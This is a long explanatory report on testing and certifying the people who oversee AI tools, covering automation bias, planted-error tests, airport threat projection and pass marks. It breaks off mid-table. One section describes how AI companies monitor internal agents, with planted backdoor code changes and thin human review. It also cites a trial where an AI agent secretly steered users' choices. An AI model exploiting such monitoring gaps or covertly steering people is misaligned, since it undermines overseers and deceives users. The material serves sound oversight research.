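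So these doctors still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training. We can't tell from the trial whether the training helped, because both groups had it. The gap between the groups also overstates how far doctors deferred to wrong advice, since correct advice could raise the comparison group's scores. Suppose doctors score 75% alone and 85% with good advice. A doctor who ignored all three flawed recommendations and used the three correct ones would average 80% over the six cases, five points below the comparison group, without having followed any wrong advice.

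A comparison group working without AI would show how much of the gap is due to deference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a no-AI baseline. Wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so at least some people abandon correct judgments or never form them.

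Skill in the task itself gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

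| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups look almost identical in the middle column, so a test in which the AI was always right would have missed the difference between them. But even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern among 20 trainee radiologists. The more senior trainees had much lower odds of automation bias (an odds ratio of 0.09), but this figure is only a rough indication because the study was small and used written descriptions instead of images.

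Professional pilots also miss faults. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, describes flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55% in scenarios where pilots had the information they needed to catch the fault. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review which concluded that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, even in experts.

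Nearly all of these doctors and pilots presumably knew that they should check a machine's advice, so they would have earned full marks for that on a situational judgment test with a knowledge instruction.

### Test sets and live mammograms

In breast screening, a reader looks at each woman's mammograms and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Few of the women have cancer, and both missed cancers and needless recalls do harm. The job therefore resembles checking a good AI tool, although readers look for disease rather than somebody else's mistakes. Screening programmes also use test sets of old mammograms with known outcomes, so researchers can compare how the same people perform in a test and at work.

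Two of these comparisons seem to disagree. In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had earlier read in the clinic. They had performed significantly better, and differed less from one another, in the clinic than in the laboratory. *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013) found reasonable agreement between clinic and test when ten expert readers in Australia each reread about 200 of their own past cases. If anything, these readers caught more cancers in the test.

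Differences in design may explain the conflict. Soh and colleagues point out that Gur's radiologists had detection software in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In their own study, the choice of cases favored the laboratory instead. Where possible, they included in each reader's set ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed. Readers normally miss far fewer than half of all cancers, so they were likely to do better on a second attempt even if the test setting had no effect. When five other readers read one of these sets, they caught a median of 70% of the cancers.

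Soh and colleagues measured the "reasonable agreement" between test and clinic with Kendall's W, which was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers could see the woman's earlier mammograms, as they can at work. For two sets of ratings, W is 0.5 if they are unrelated, and the equivalent rank correlation is 2W − 1, or about 0.45 here. The five readers who took the same test twice under identical conditions reached a W of only 0.77, equivalent to a correlation of 0.54. Most of the disagreement between test and clinic therefore seems to come from readers' ordinary inconsistency when they see the same difficult image twice.

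For certification, it matters more whether people who do well on a test set also do well on the different cases they meet at work. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared test and clinical results for 83 American radiologists. *The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set* did the same for 452 readers in England's screening programme who had each completed at least five 60-case test sets.

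| Readers | Measure | Correlation between test and work |
|---|---|---|
| American | Recalling women who needed it (sensitivity) | 0.15 |
| American | Not recalling women who didn't (specificity) | 0.14 |
| English | Cancers found, relative to cases read | 0.18 |
| English | Share of women recalled | 0.15 |
| English | Share of recalled women who had cancer | 0.26 |

The English study's correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation, although the study calls its correlations strong. The American correlations were not statistically significant. These test sets use real images and require real detection, yet they predicted performance at work about as weakly as the average SJT predicts supervisors' ratings.

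Test scores are only weakly related to performance at work partly because chance affects the work records. The American radiologists had encountered an average of 26 cancers each in three years. With so few cancers, chance alone would typically move the recorded rate of a radiologist whose true detection rate is 87% by about seven points. An English reader with 4,500 cases would find about 35 cancers, but chance would typically move that number up or down by about six. The tests must therefore measure the underlying skill somewhat better than the table suggests, but these data don't show how much better.

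Low scores did identify a weaker group. English readers with an exceptionally poor result on any test set found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, about 9% fewer than the 7.9 found by other readers. This difference is a good reason to offer the group more training, but a much weaker reason to bar any one of them, because many in the group will have been as good as their colleagues.

Holding a test at officers' own desks to make it more realistic may make little difference. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 335 Australian radiologists who took test sets either at a workshop or at their workplace, and found no significant difference between the two groups overall. Both groups knew they were being tested and that no patient depended on their answers.

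### Rare errors

A test needs many AI errors to measure anyone precisely, but a good AI tool makes few. People may therefore miss a larger share of errors in real use than on the test, because people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described this prevalence effect in 2005.

Radiologists may also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Miglioretti and colleagues describe a study by Evans and colleagues, who slipped mammograms with known cancers into ordinary clinical work, slowly enough that about 1% of cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When the same mammograms appeared in a test set where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. However, the first reading took place in a busy clinic and the second in a test, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

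In an earlier study that kept the setting constant, David Gur and colleagues gave 14 radiologists sets of chest images with five different rates of abnormality and found that the rate had no effect on performance. But they measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which describes how well people separate abnormal images from normal ones across all possible thresholds. Like sensitivity (d'), this area does not change if people only become more reluctant to report abnormalities. Both studies could be right if rarity affects response bias but not the ability to discriminate.

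A higher threshold alone can make an overseer miss many more errors. Overseer A in the earlier example had a d' of 1.68, caught 80% of wrong outputs and objected to 20% of right ones. If, after months of almost faultless output, A objects to only 5% of right outputs, A will catch about 51% of wrong ones with the same d'.

However, the threshold explanation does not fit a later analysis by Gur and colleagues, in which radiologists were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rarer. Growing reluctance would have had the opposite effect. So it is still unclear how much of the difference that Evans and colleagues found was due to rarity and how much to the working conditions.

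Some evidence suggests that a test predicts performance at work better when the errors in it are rare and hard to see. Miglioretti and colleagues varied both in test sets for radiologists. In sets where 14% of the women had cancer and many of the cancers were subtle, sensitivity correlated at 0.46 with sensitivity in the clinic. In sets where 28% had cancer, the correlation was close to zero. Nearly everyone finds obvious cancers, so they can't separate good readers from mediocre ones, but Miglioretti and colleagues could not explain why a lower rate of cancer should help. The 0.46 estimate comes from only 36 sets of results, with a confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.69. A set with equally subtle cancers but twice as many of them gave a correlation of −0.51 among 15 radiologists, an implausible figure that shows how much chance affects results in groups this small.

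A test for benefits officers that copied this design would be very long. At an error rate of 14%, an officer would have to check about 143 files to see 20 errors, which would take about 12 hours at five minutes each. Even then, errors in the test would be 140 times as common as with a tool that makes one mistake in 1,000 claims. The alternative is to place known errors in officers' ordinary work, which the next section covers.

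### Workload and the cost of objecting

Officers usually have enough time for every file in a test, but often not at work. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a heavy workload, complex tasks and limited time make automation bias more likely in medicine, and nothing reliably removes it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, as when an officer has to check a thirty-page scan with the employer's letter on page 22 rather than a two-page form.

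Time pressure would reduce the number of errors caught even if it didn't impair anyone's judgment. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to read a file properly, and the office allows an average of three. The officer can then read 60% of the files and has to sign the rest unread. If the officer finds 80% of the errors in the files they read, they will catch 48% of all errors, but a test without a time limit would record 80%.

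Developers can easily add a time limit to the test based on the actual workload. But officers who know they are being tested will read every file as fast as they can, whereas at work they choose which files to skip. Those choices, such as skipping claims the tool marks as routine, may determine which errors get through.

Objecting at work also has social consequences that a test removes. An officer who overrides the tool may annoy a colleague who wants the queue cleared, or have to explain to a manager why their override rate is twice the office average. In the test, they only have to click "object", so an officer who objects freely there may let the same doubtful recommendation stand at work.

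Breast screening services in Australia face a similar pressure from official standards. These advise them to recall no more than 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones. Soh and colleagues considered whether this made their ten expert readers more reluctant to recall women in the clinic than in the test. If it had, the readers should also have recalled more healthy women in the test, but they did not, so the target had no visible effect on them. An inexperienced officer with an impatient manager may be easier to influence than these experts were.

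A benefits office could directly measure how much social pressure discourages officers from objecting. It could show managers the override rates of a randomly chosen half of its officers for some weeks and keep the other half's private. If the officers whose rates are shown object less often, and especially if they let more real errors through, the problem lies in how the office treats objections, and retesting the officers would not fix it.

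### Hazard perception tests for drivers

The best precedent for a scenario test of how well people spot trouble is the hazard perception test, which learner drivers in Britain have had to take since November 2002. Candidates watch videos filmed from the driver's seat and press a button as soon as they see a hazard developing, such as a car about to pull out of a side road. Helman, Weekley and Marino explain the scoring in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* (2025). Each hazard has a scoring window that opens when a skilled driver could first predict it, and earlier presses within the window earn more points, up to five. A press outside the window earns nothing, and software can disqualify people who press constantly.

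Unlike an ordinary SJT, the hazard perception test for drivers requires people to spot the problem themselves, and it deters them from flagging everything as a hazard. It also predicts crashes to some extent. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, report on drivers in Queensland, Australia, who took the test when they already had provisional licences. Those who failed were 25% more likely than those who passed to crash while driving in the following year (confidence interval 6% to 48%), after adjustment for age, sex and how much they drove. Those who failed were also 17% more likely to have crashed before the test.

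Horswill and colleagues set the pass mark by a statistical method. If they used the same crash records to set the mark and to calculate the 25% higher crash rate among drivers who failed, that figure is probably somewhat too high. Even if it is accurate, a driver's result is a weak predictor of whether that driver will crash. If 100 of every 1,000 drivers who passed had a crash within a year, 125 of every 1,000 who failed would have one and 875 would not.

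*Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026) describes another Australian study in which only drivers who needed at least three attempts to pass had a clearly higher risk. Repeated failure is better evidence of a lack of skill than a single failure, which may often be bad luck.

British crash records from after 2002 are also encouraging. Kinnear (2017), summarising the evidence for the transport research company TRL, reports that the test's introduction was associated with fewer crashes of some types. Helman and colleagues cite a large 2008 study which found that drivers with better scores had fewer collisions, and that 96% of candidates had used practice materials. If the test did make roads safer, it may have done so mainly by getting nearly everyone to practise looking for hazards, and only partly by delaying the people who failed.

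Practice can raise test scores without reducing crashes overall. In one American trial that Raftery and Wundersitz review, newly qualified drivers aged 16 to 18 took a 40-minute course on nine risky situations. They did better on a hazard test afterwards, but over the next year they had no fewer crashes overall than untrained drivers. Trained men crashed less often than untrained men, while trained women crashed slightly more often than untrained women, though the difference among women could easily be chance.

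A longer course had clearer effects on behaviour. Horswill and colleagues randomly assigned drivers to six weekly online sessions or to no training, and recorded their driving with cameras in their own cars. About eight weeks after the course, trained drivers braked hard less often and spent less time speeding than the control group. One exercise asked them to practise on real roads, which might have helped the training carry over. Raftery and Wundersitz conclude that training reliably improves test performance, but that evidence that it reduces crashes is limited. They warn that sending people who fail the test to a training course could be counterproductive if it helps them pass without making them safer.

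Oversight is a harder case than driving. Drivers encounter hazards on most journeys, so they keep practising, and they suffer the consequences when they miss one. A benefits officer rarely encounters an error. If they miss one, the claimant suffers the consequences and the officer may never find out.

### When the AI system changes

Test items become outdated. By 2015, the videos in the British hazard test looked old, and the licensing agency began to replace them with computer-generated versions. It also wanted to add new kinds of hazard, such as e-bikes, without filming them. Nobody checked whether the new clips still measured the skill until Helman and colleagues did in 2025.

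Researchers gave 16 of the computer-generated clips, containing 18 hazards, to 105 experienced drivers and 73 learners. The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 points out of 100 and the learners 48.3, so the clips as a whole still distinguished the two groups, but the learners did better on two hazards. For three other scenes, the researchers still had the original film, and people scored higher on the film than on its computer-generated copy. With only three scenes the comparison is tentative, but it suggests that redrawing a scene can alone change an item's difficulty.

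AI changes faster than roads do. According to the World Economic Forum piece, a version of GPT-4 scored 39% on a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions in late 2023, and the leading model scored about 94% in 2026, while human experts score roughly 65%. The piece argues that each such jump raises the standard an overseer must meet and takes away the practice that would help them meet it.

A better tool makes fewer errors, and the ones that remain are likely to be the ones that are hard to see. Suppose a benefits tool makes 100 errors in 10,000 claims, of which 80 are obvious and 20 subtle. An officer who catches 95% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones catches 82 in total. The next version of the tool eliminates nine-tenths of the obvious errors and half of the subtle ones:

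| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 10 |
| Errors the officer catches | 82 | About 11 |
| Share of errors caught | 82% | 59% |
| Errors that get through | 18 | About 7 |

The officer's skill is the same, and fewer claimants receive wrong decisions, but a certificate implying that this officer catches four errors in five is no longer accurate. The certificate may also no longer identify the best officers. If all the officers catch nearly all the obvious errors, most of the differences between their scores on the old version could come from luck and a few subtle cases, and only the subtle cases still matter much.

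The new version may also make new kinds of errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that systems which act more independently can produce new anomalies, and that a model's performance can change over time even when nobody replaces it, which they call model drift. An officer who knows only the old faults may miss new ones.

Mammography offers only indirect evidence on this point. Test sets with subtle cancers predicted clinical work best, which suggests that developers should collect the current tool's hardest errors, since those are the most likely to resemble its successor's. To find out whether success carries over, an agency could save errors from each version and use them for the two-tool comparison suggested earlier.

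Developers can measure how quickly their items become outdated by running the old files through each new version of the tool. Suppose an item bank contains 200 files that the tool got wrong, and each new version corrects 60% of the remaining errors. The tool would still get 80 of the files wrong after one update and 32 after two. The other files could still test whether an officer can find evidence and apply the rules, but they would give a misleading picture of the mistakes to expect from the tool at work.

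### Skill loss after a year with AI

An officer's ability to check claims might decline even if the tool never changed. Officers gained the knowledge they need to check claims by deciding claims themselves, and the tool now makes most of those decisions.

Medicine has the most direct evidence that unaided performance can get worse. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Gan and Gan describe a study in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at several centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

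Doctors may have lost skill because they came to rely on the AI. But the study was observational, so the researchers did not control who used AI or when. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Doctors may also have been busier or made less effort on the days without AI. Gan and Gan therefore treat the result as evidence that unaided detection declined, but do not settle on a cause. To isolate skill loss, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them examine the same recordings unaided.

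Research on pilots makes skill loss plausible. In a simulator study that Gan and Gan cite, airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In another study, of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. This is discouraging for benefits officers, whose work is all thinking. An old certificate or a long career may be a poorer guide to their current skill than the number of claims they have decided by themselves in the past few months.

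Gan and Gan also use a mathematical model to show why a sensible organisation might let the skill decline. When the AI works well, an extra hour of human practice prevents few additional errors, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their hypothetical numerical example, replacing a weaker automated checker with a more informative one raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker is working. On the day the checker first fails, staff who had used the more informative one detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff who had used the weaker one.

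Retraining people once the AI fails comes too late for the decisions they must make in the meantime. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. To have 100 units of skill left after three months of losses, just before the training takes effect, they must start with 100/0.9³, or about 137 units. An officer who barely met the standard on the day of the test would fall below it within a month of stopping practice.

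Some professions require recent practice as well as a qualification. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and a nuclear reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. A benefits office that copied such a rule should count only claims that an officer decided before seeing the AI tool's recommendation, because an officer can sign 40 claims a week without opening a file.

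## Tests with planted errors

An officer who has decided many claims without the tool in recent months may still miss its mistakes. To test this, the office can plant known errors among realistic recommendations and count how many errors the officer catches and how many correct recommendations the officer wrongly flags.

Testers can plant the errors in a set of practice files or in the officer's ordinary queue. The table compares both methods with the cheaper kinds of test.

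| Method | What it observes | Realism | Cost | Danger to real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | What the officer knows about the rules and the tool | Low | Low | None |
| SJT | Which response the officer chooses once the test has described the problem | Low to moderate | Low, apart from writing the items | None |
| Practice files with planted errors | Whether the officer finds errors when trying hard | High | Hours of each officer's time, and a supply of verified files | None |
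| Planted errors in live work | Whether the officer finds errors on an ordinary day | Highest | Software to insert and withdraw files, and new errors all year | Some |

The biggest change comes between the second and third rows, because the officer first has to find something in the third. Live work adds the full queue, the tiredness and the long runs of correct output that make errors easier to miss. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on software security, proposes a measure for each of the last two rows. A reviewer's catch rate on planted faults without AI help would indicate competence, and changes in that rate over time would indicate vigilance.

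### Testing with and without an automated checker

Many overseers will have software that helps them check, such as a program that compares each recommendation with the file and flags mismatches. A good result with such a checker could be due mostly to the software. Gan and Gan propose a way to separate the software's contribution from the overseer's.

1. The organisation names the kind of error people must catch and the evidence they would still have if the checker stopped working.
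2. It collects cases that nobody taking the test has seen, and independent judges establish the right answer to each. If natural errors are too rare, it plants errors in cases it has otherwise verified.
3. The same people review some cases with the checker and others without it.
4. The organisation counts false alarms as well as misses, and also scores the checker by itself.

In their illustrative mathematical model, which uses assumed inputs, reviewers who object to 5% of correct outputs catch 91.1% of errors with the checker and 50.0% without it. Nobody has measured these rates in a workplace. The two catch rates correspond to a sensitivity (d') of 2.99 and 1.645. If the reviewers and the checker supply independent evidence, their squared d' values add up, so the checker contributes 2.99² − 1.645², or about 6.25.

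The checker should also score 6.25 when tested alone. If people using it reached only 6.25 in total, they would still catch about 80% of errors, which might satisfy a manager, but they would add nothing to what the software does alone. They might be approving everything it doesn't flag. Gan and Gan note that a shortfall can have other causes, such as people and checker missing the same errors, or a checker that gives only a pass or fail when a graded score would be more informative.

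The two catch rates can be compared only because the false-alarm rate is the same. If the reviewers without the checker objected to 20% of correct outputs instead of 5%, they would catch 78.9% of errors without being any more skilled.

### How many errors a test needs

An officer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The officer might therefore miss almost a third of errors or hardly any.

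To show with 95% confidence that an officer misses fewer than 5% of errors, an agency must plant 59 errors, and the officer must catch them all. Someone who misses exactly 5% would catch n errors in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 59. If the agency allows one miss, the test needs 93 errors.

Good officers will often fail such a test. Someone who misses 2% of errors in the long run has about a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row, and someone who misses 1% has a 55% chance. The test also takes almost ten hours if it has as many correct files as wrong ones, 118 in total, and each file takes five minutes.

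Measuring sensitivity takes even more files, because the false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 wrong and 100 correct cases would measure the unaided d' in their illustration with a standard error of about 0.25. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%, the catch rate could then be between about 31% and 69%. Using 400 correct cases instead reduces the standard error to 0.16 and narrows the range to about 38% to 62%, but an officer would need a full working week to review the 500 files. The method is therefore more practical for testing a whole office than a single officer. Testing twenty officers with 20 errors each would give a fairly good estimate of how many errors the office misses, but not of how many each officer misses.

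### Fictional weapons in airport baggage

Airports get enough errors by planting them throughout the day. In threat image projection, software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Under EU rules, screeners whose scores are too low must take extra training.

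Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To estimate reliability, they split each screener's results in two and compared the halves. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. Buser and colleagues cite advice that reliability should be at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions with consequences for an individual. By the formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 projections per screener and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

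The airport added threats to 2.9% of bags. If a benefits office planted errors at the same rate, an officer who handles 2,000 claims a year would see 58 planted errors a year. The officer would need almost three years to see 170, although fewer would be enough if officers differ more in ability than screeners do. False alarms would be easier to measure. If the tool makes only one mistake in 1,000 claims, nearly every objection to a claim without a planted error is a false alarm, so the office would not need to plant correct claims.

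Airports usually score screeners only on the share of projected threats they catch, which does not penalise false alarms. Some systems for checked luggage can measure false alarms too, because they insert recordings of whole bags, some of them harmless. This works only where screeners can't see the real bag. Benefits officers rarely see the claimant, so an office could likewise insert whole invented claims.

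#### Whether the scores predict real detection

Auditors also test screeners covertly by trying to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Buser and colleagues found that projection scores predicted the results of about 1,190 covert tests on 474 screeners. These results are better evidence than a supervisor's opinion because the auditors knew what was in each bag. But each screener faced only two or three covert tests on average, so the finding supports using projection scores to compare groups more than to judge individuals. Earlier, Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between projection scores and covert test results in one set of data and no correlation in another.

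*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) cites evidence that screeners who catch more projected threats also do better on a computer-based certification test of threat detection, taken away from the checkpoint. This suggests that practice files could be a cheaper substitute for planting errors in live work. The evidence gives little support to an SJT, because the certification test also requires people to find the threat.

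#### When the tests stop being secret

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses all three methods: an annual computer test of X-ray images, projections in live work, and covert tests. *Aviation Security* (2016), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that TSA hired a contractor to repeat the covert tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, which suggested that the earlier pass rates had been too high.

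TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Airports had trouble finding people the screeners would not recognise, and one small airport used new recruits and members of the National Guard. The projection data also had gaps. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the national database, partly because new machines were incompatible with the software. GAO recommended collecting complete data and has since recorded that recommendation as implemented.

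A manager who plants errors in their own team's queue would have the same difficulty, and would also look better if the team did well. Someone outside the office should therefore choose the errors, insert them and keep the scores.

### The people behind AI companies' monitors

AI companies have begun to test their software with planted errors, but there is no published evidence that they test the people who oversee it in the same way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines how these companies supervise the AI agents that do much of their internal research and programming. Other AI systems monitor the agents and flag suspicious behaviour, and people review a small selection of the flags.

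Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures of varying severity in records of real agents' work and measuring what the monitors missed. Pistillo and colleagues write that no comparable test of the human reviewers had been "run or publicly shared", though a company could have run one privately. They quote Anthropic as saying it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

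One proposal is to plant flaws, such as a code change that gives attackers a hidden way in, across all the agents' activity. The score would be the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and the people miss. The cited precedents are airport screening and American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose contents only the organisers know.

Such a score would be useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the whole system works, but it would reveal little about the reviewers. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, and people review about 50. If those 50 were chosen at random, a person would see one in 2,000 flagged flaws. Automated filtering should improve the odds, but most of the missed flaws could still be ones that no person saw.

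To measure the reviewers, a company would have to plant flaws among the records that reach them. If one in ten of the 50 weekly records contained a planted flaw, the reviewers as a group would see 59 in about 12 weeks. The company should also show reviewers some of the flaws that the monitors failed to flag. Otherwise the test would cover only flaws that software already finds.

### Errors that look planted

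A high score on planted errors is reassuring only if the tool's own errors are about as hard to find. Gan and Gan stress that the method measures only how well people detect the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

Airports have had trouble making fictional threats convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and after adjusting for the mix of easy and hard images, 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, while in others it lay where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added the threat to a bag. Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so the researchers think scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch.

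Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, give a milder assessment. They found visible flaws in only one in six images, and these flaws had a small effect on detection compared with other factors.

A benefits office can make its planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes that the tool really made, with the personal details changed. To check how well planted errors stand in for natural ones, Ghanem suggests dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own flaws by the miss rate on flaws planted independently. A ratio of 1 would mean that the planted flaws are a fair substitute. If officers miss 40% of the tool's own errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the test overstates how well they catch the tool's own errors.

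However, calculating the ratio requires natural errors, which are scarce. The 200-officer agency described earlier would find about 20 in a year by rechecking 5% of its claims. If officers had missed eight of the 20, the miss rate would be 40%, with a confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. Even if the miss rate for planted errors were known to be exactly 20%, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 3.

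Officers may also learn to recognise the planted claims, for example because invented claimants might have no earlier correspondence or every planted file might arrive on a Monday. With 58 planted errors a year and two natural ones, an officer who looked only for signs of planting could catch almost every error that counted towards the score. The office should therefore vary when planted files arrive, give invented claimants a full history, and keep replacing the planted errors. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least a tenth of its images every year.

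Even planted errors that look exactly like real ones change the job, because officers who know that errors are coming have a reason to keep looking. Airports use projections partly to counteract people's tendency to miss rare threats. If a benefits office planted errors for three months and then stopped, officers' catch rates might fall again. A score from those three months would measure how well officers work while the programme is running, which is an argument for running it permanently.

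### Risks to real claims

If the office plants an error in the recommendation on a genuine claim and the officer signs it without noticing, somebody might lose their benefit because of a test. Airports avoid this by removing the fictional threat and having the screener look at the real bag again.

Invented claims are safer, provided that the software stops them before they trigger a payment, a letter or an entry in the official statistics. An AI company would similarly have to keep a planted code change out of the working system if a reviewer approved it. Invented claims would also make real claimants wait, because at five minutes each, 58 of them would take up nearly five hours of an officer's time a year.

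Staff may resent the programme, especially if scores affect their pay, as they do at some airports. They would probably resent it more if the whole programme were kept secret and somebody discovered it. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that the system monitored their performance, but not which bag would contain the next threat. The same arrangement would suit a benefits office.

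### Cases without an agreed answer

Competent people can disagree about whether an output is unfair, as the earlier example of hiring software showed, and nobody can plant an error where there is no agreed answer. If developers leave such cases out of the catch rate, the score covers only the part of the job where people agree on the answer, which may not be the part that worries them most.

An office can still measure how strongly the tool influences its officers in disputed cases, even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose 100 officers receive the same invented borderline claim. The tool recommends refusal to 50 of them, chosen at random, and approval to the other 50. If 40 officers in the first group refuse the claim and only 15 in the second do, the recommendation has changed the refusal rate by 50 percentage points.

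Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial based on a similar idea, in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. Some influence from the AI is reasonable when a case could go either way, so such a result doesn't measure how often people were wrong. It would be a sign, though, that officers' approval is not much of an independent check.

### What a situational judgment test can add

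Planted errors measure detection better than an SJT does, but they often reveal little about what people do after they find an error. At an airport, the screener learns that a planted threat was fictional as soon as they press the button, so the exercise ends before they have to deal with a passenger who may be carrying a bomb. Similarly, if an invented claim disappears when the officer objects to it, the office learns that the officer found the error, but not whether they would report it.

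An SJT can cover those later decisions, especially in situations an office would not want to stage. For example, the tool might begin refusing every claim from one district, or a manager might tell officers to stop reporting faults until the end of the month. Acting these out with staff would be expensive and possibly harmful, while a written scenario costs little. The best answer to each item should still depend on the facts.

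An SJT can also include disputed cases if the office uses it for training and not for certification.

Planted errors would also let an agency check whether SJT scores predict how well officers detect errors. Natural errors are too rare for this. In the earlier example, even a good test's scores had a correlation of only about 0.18 with detection of natural errors over a year. If the same officers were each given 58 planted errors, the expected correlation would be about 0.41. An agency with 200 officers could detect a correlation of that size within a year. If it found none, it would know to use the SJT only for decisions about what to do once somebody has found an error.

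## Certifying overseers: pass marks, false passes and renewal

An agency with thousands of overseers may still prefer to certify them with an SJT alone, because that costs far less than planting errors all year. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The competence to oversee AI belongs to the individual officer.
2. The SJT score reflects that competence.
3. The pass mark separates officers who are good enough from those who are not.
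4. Officers who do well on the test also do well in the job.
5. They remain good enough until they have to renew the certificate.

If all five hold, a deployer can use the certificate as evidence that it has met the competence requirement in Article 26. If any fails, a certified officer may still let most of the tool's errors through.

### Where the argument is weak

Organisations often divide the work of oversight, as Gaube and colleagues point out, so one person's certificate could not cover all of it. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, a system designer might watch for declining accuracy over many reports, and a compliance officer might use patients' reports to demand that the developer retrain the model. Competence still depends partly on the individual. For instance, experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions better than beginners did.

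Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A certificate could strengthen that illusion. If an officer who has only three minutes to review each file misses an error, a manager can point to the certificate and blame the officer.

An ordinary SJT describes the problem and asks what to do about it, so the score reflects only how well people choose a response, not whether they would have noticed the problem themselves. When people can answer most items without reading the scenario, it is doubtful that the score reflects even how well they choose a response.

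There is also little evidence that people who pass would oversee AI well on the job. Radiologists' scores on test sets were only weakly related to their records at work, even though those tests do require detection, partly because chance affects the records. Competence may also fade before renewal, since doctors found fewer growths when working without AI after their hospitals had introduced it. Gan and Gan point out that the AI Act does not specify how overseers should maintain their competence while AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify it for periods when an automated component is unavailable.

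That leaves the pass mark, whose effect can be calculated.

### What a pass would mean

Suppose that half the candidates are competent, half pass, and test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and are jointly normal. If r is the correlation between them, the share of passers who are competent is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from geometry. We can split job performance into a part that the score predicts and an independent remainder. If we plot everyone's score against their remainder, the points form a round cloud, and the share of people in any wedge of it depends only on the wedge's angle. Those who pass fill half the circle, or 180°. Those who pass and are competent fill 90° plus the angle whose sine is r. When r is 0.5, that angle is 30°, so competent people fill 120° of the 180° and make up 67% of those who pass.

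| Correlation with job performance | Basis | Competent people among 100 who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A coin toss | 50 |
| 0.26 | Corrected average for SJTs across occupations | 58 |
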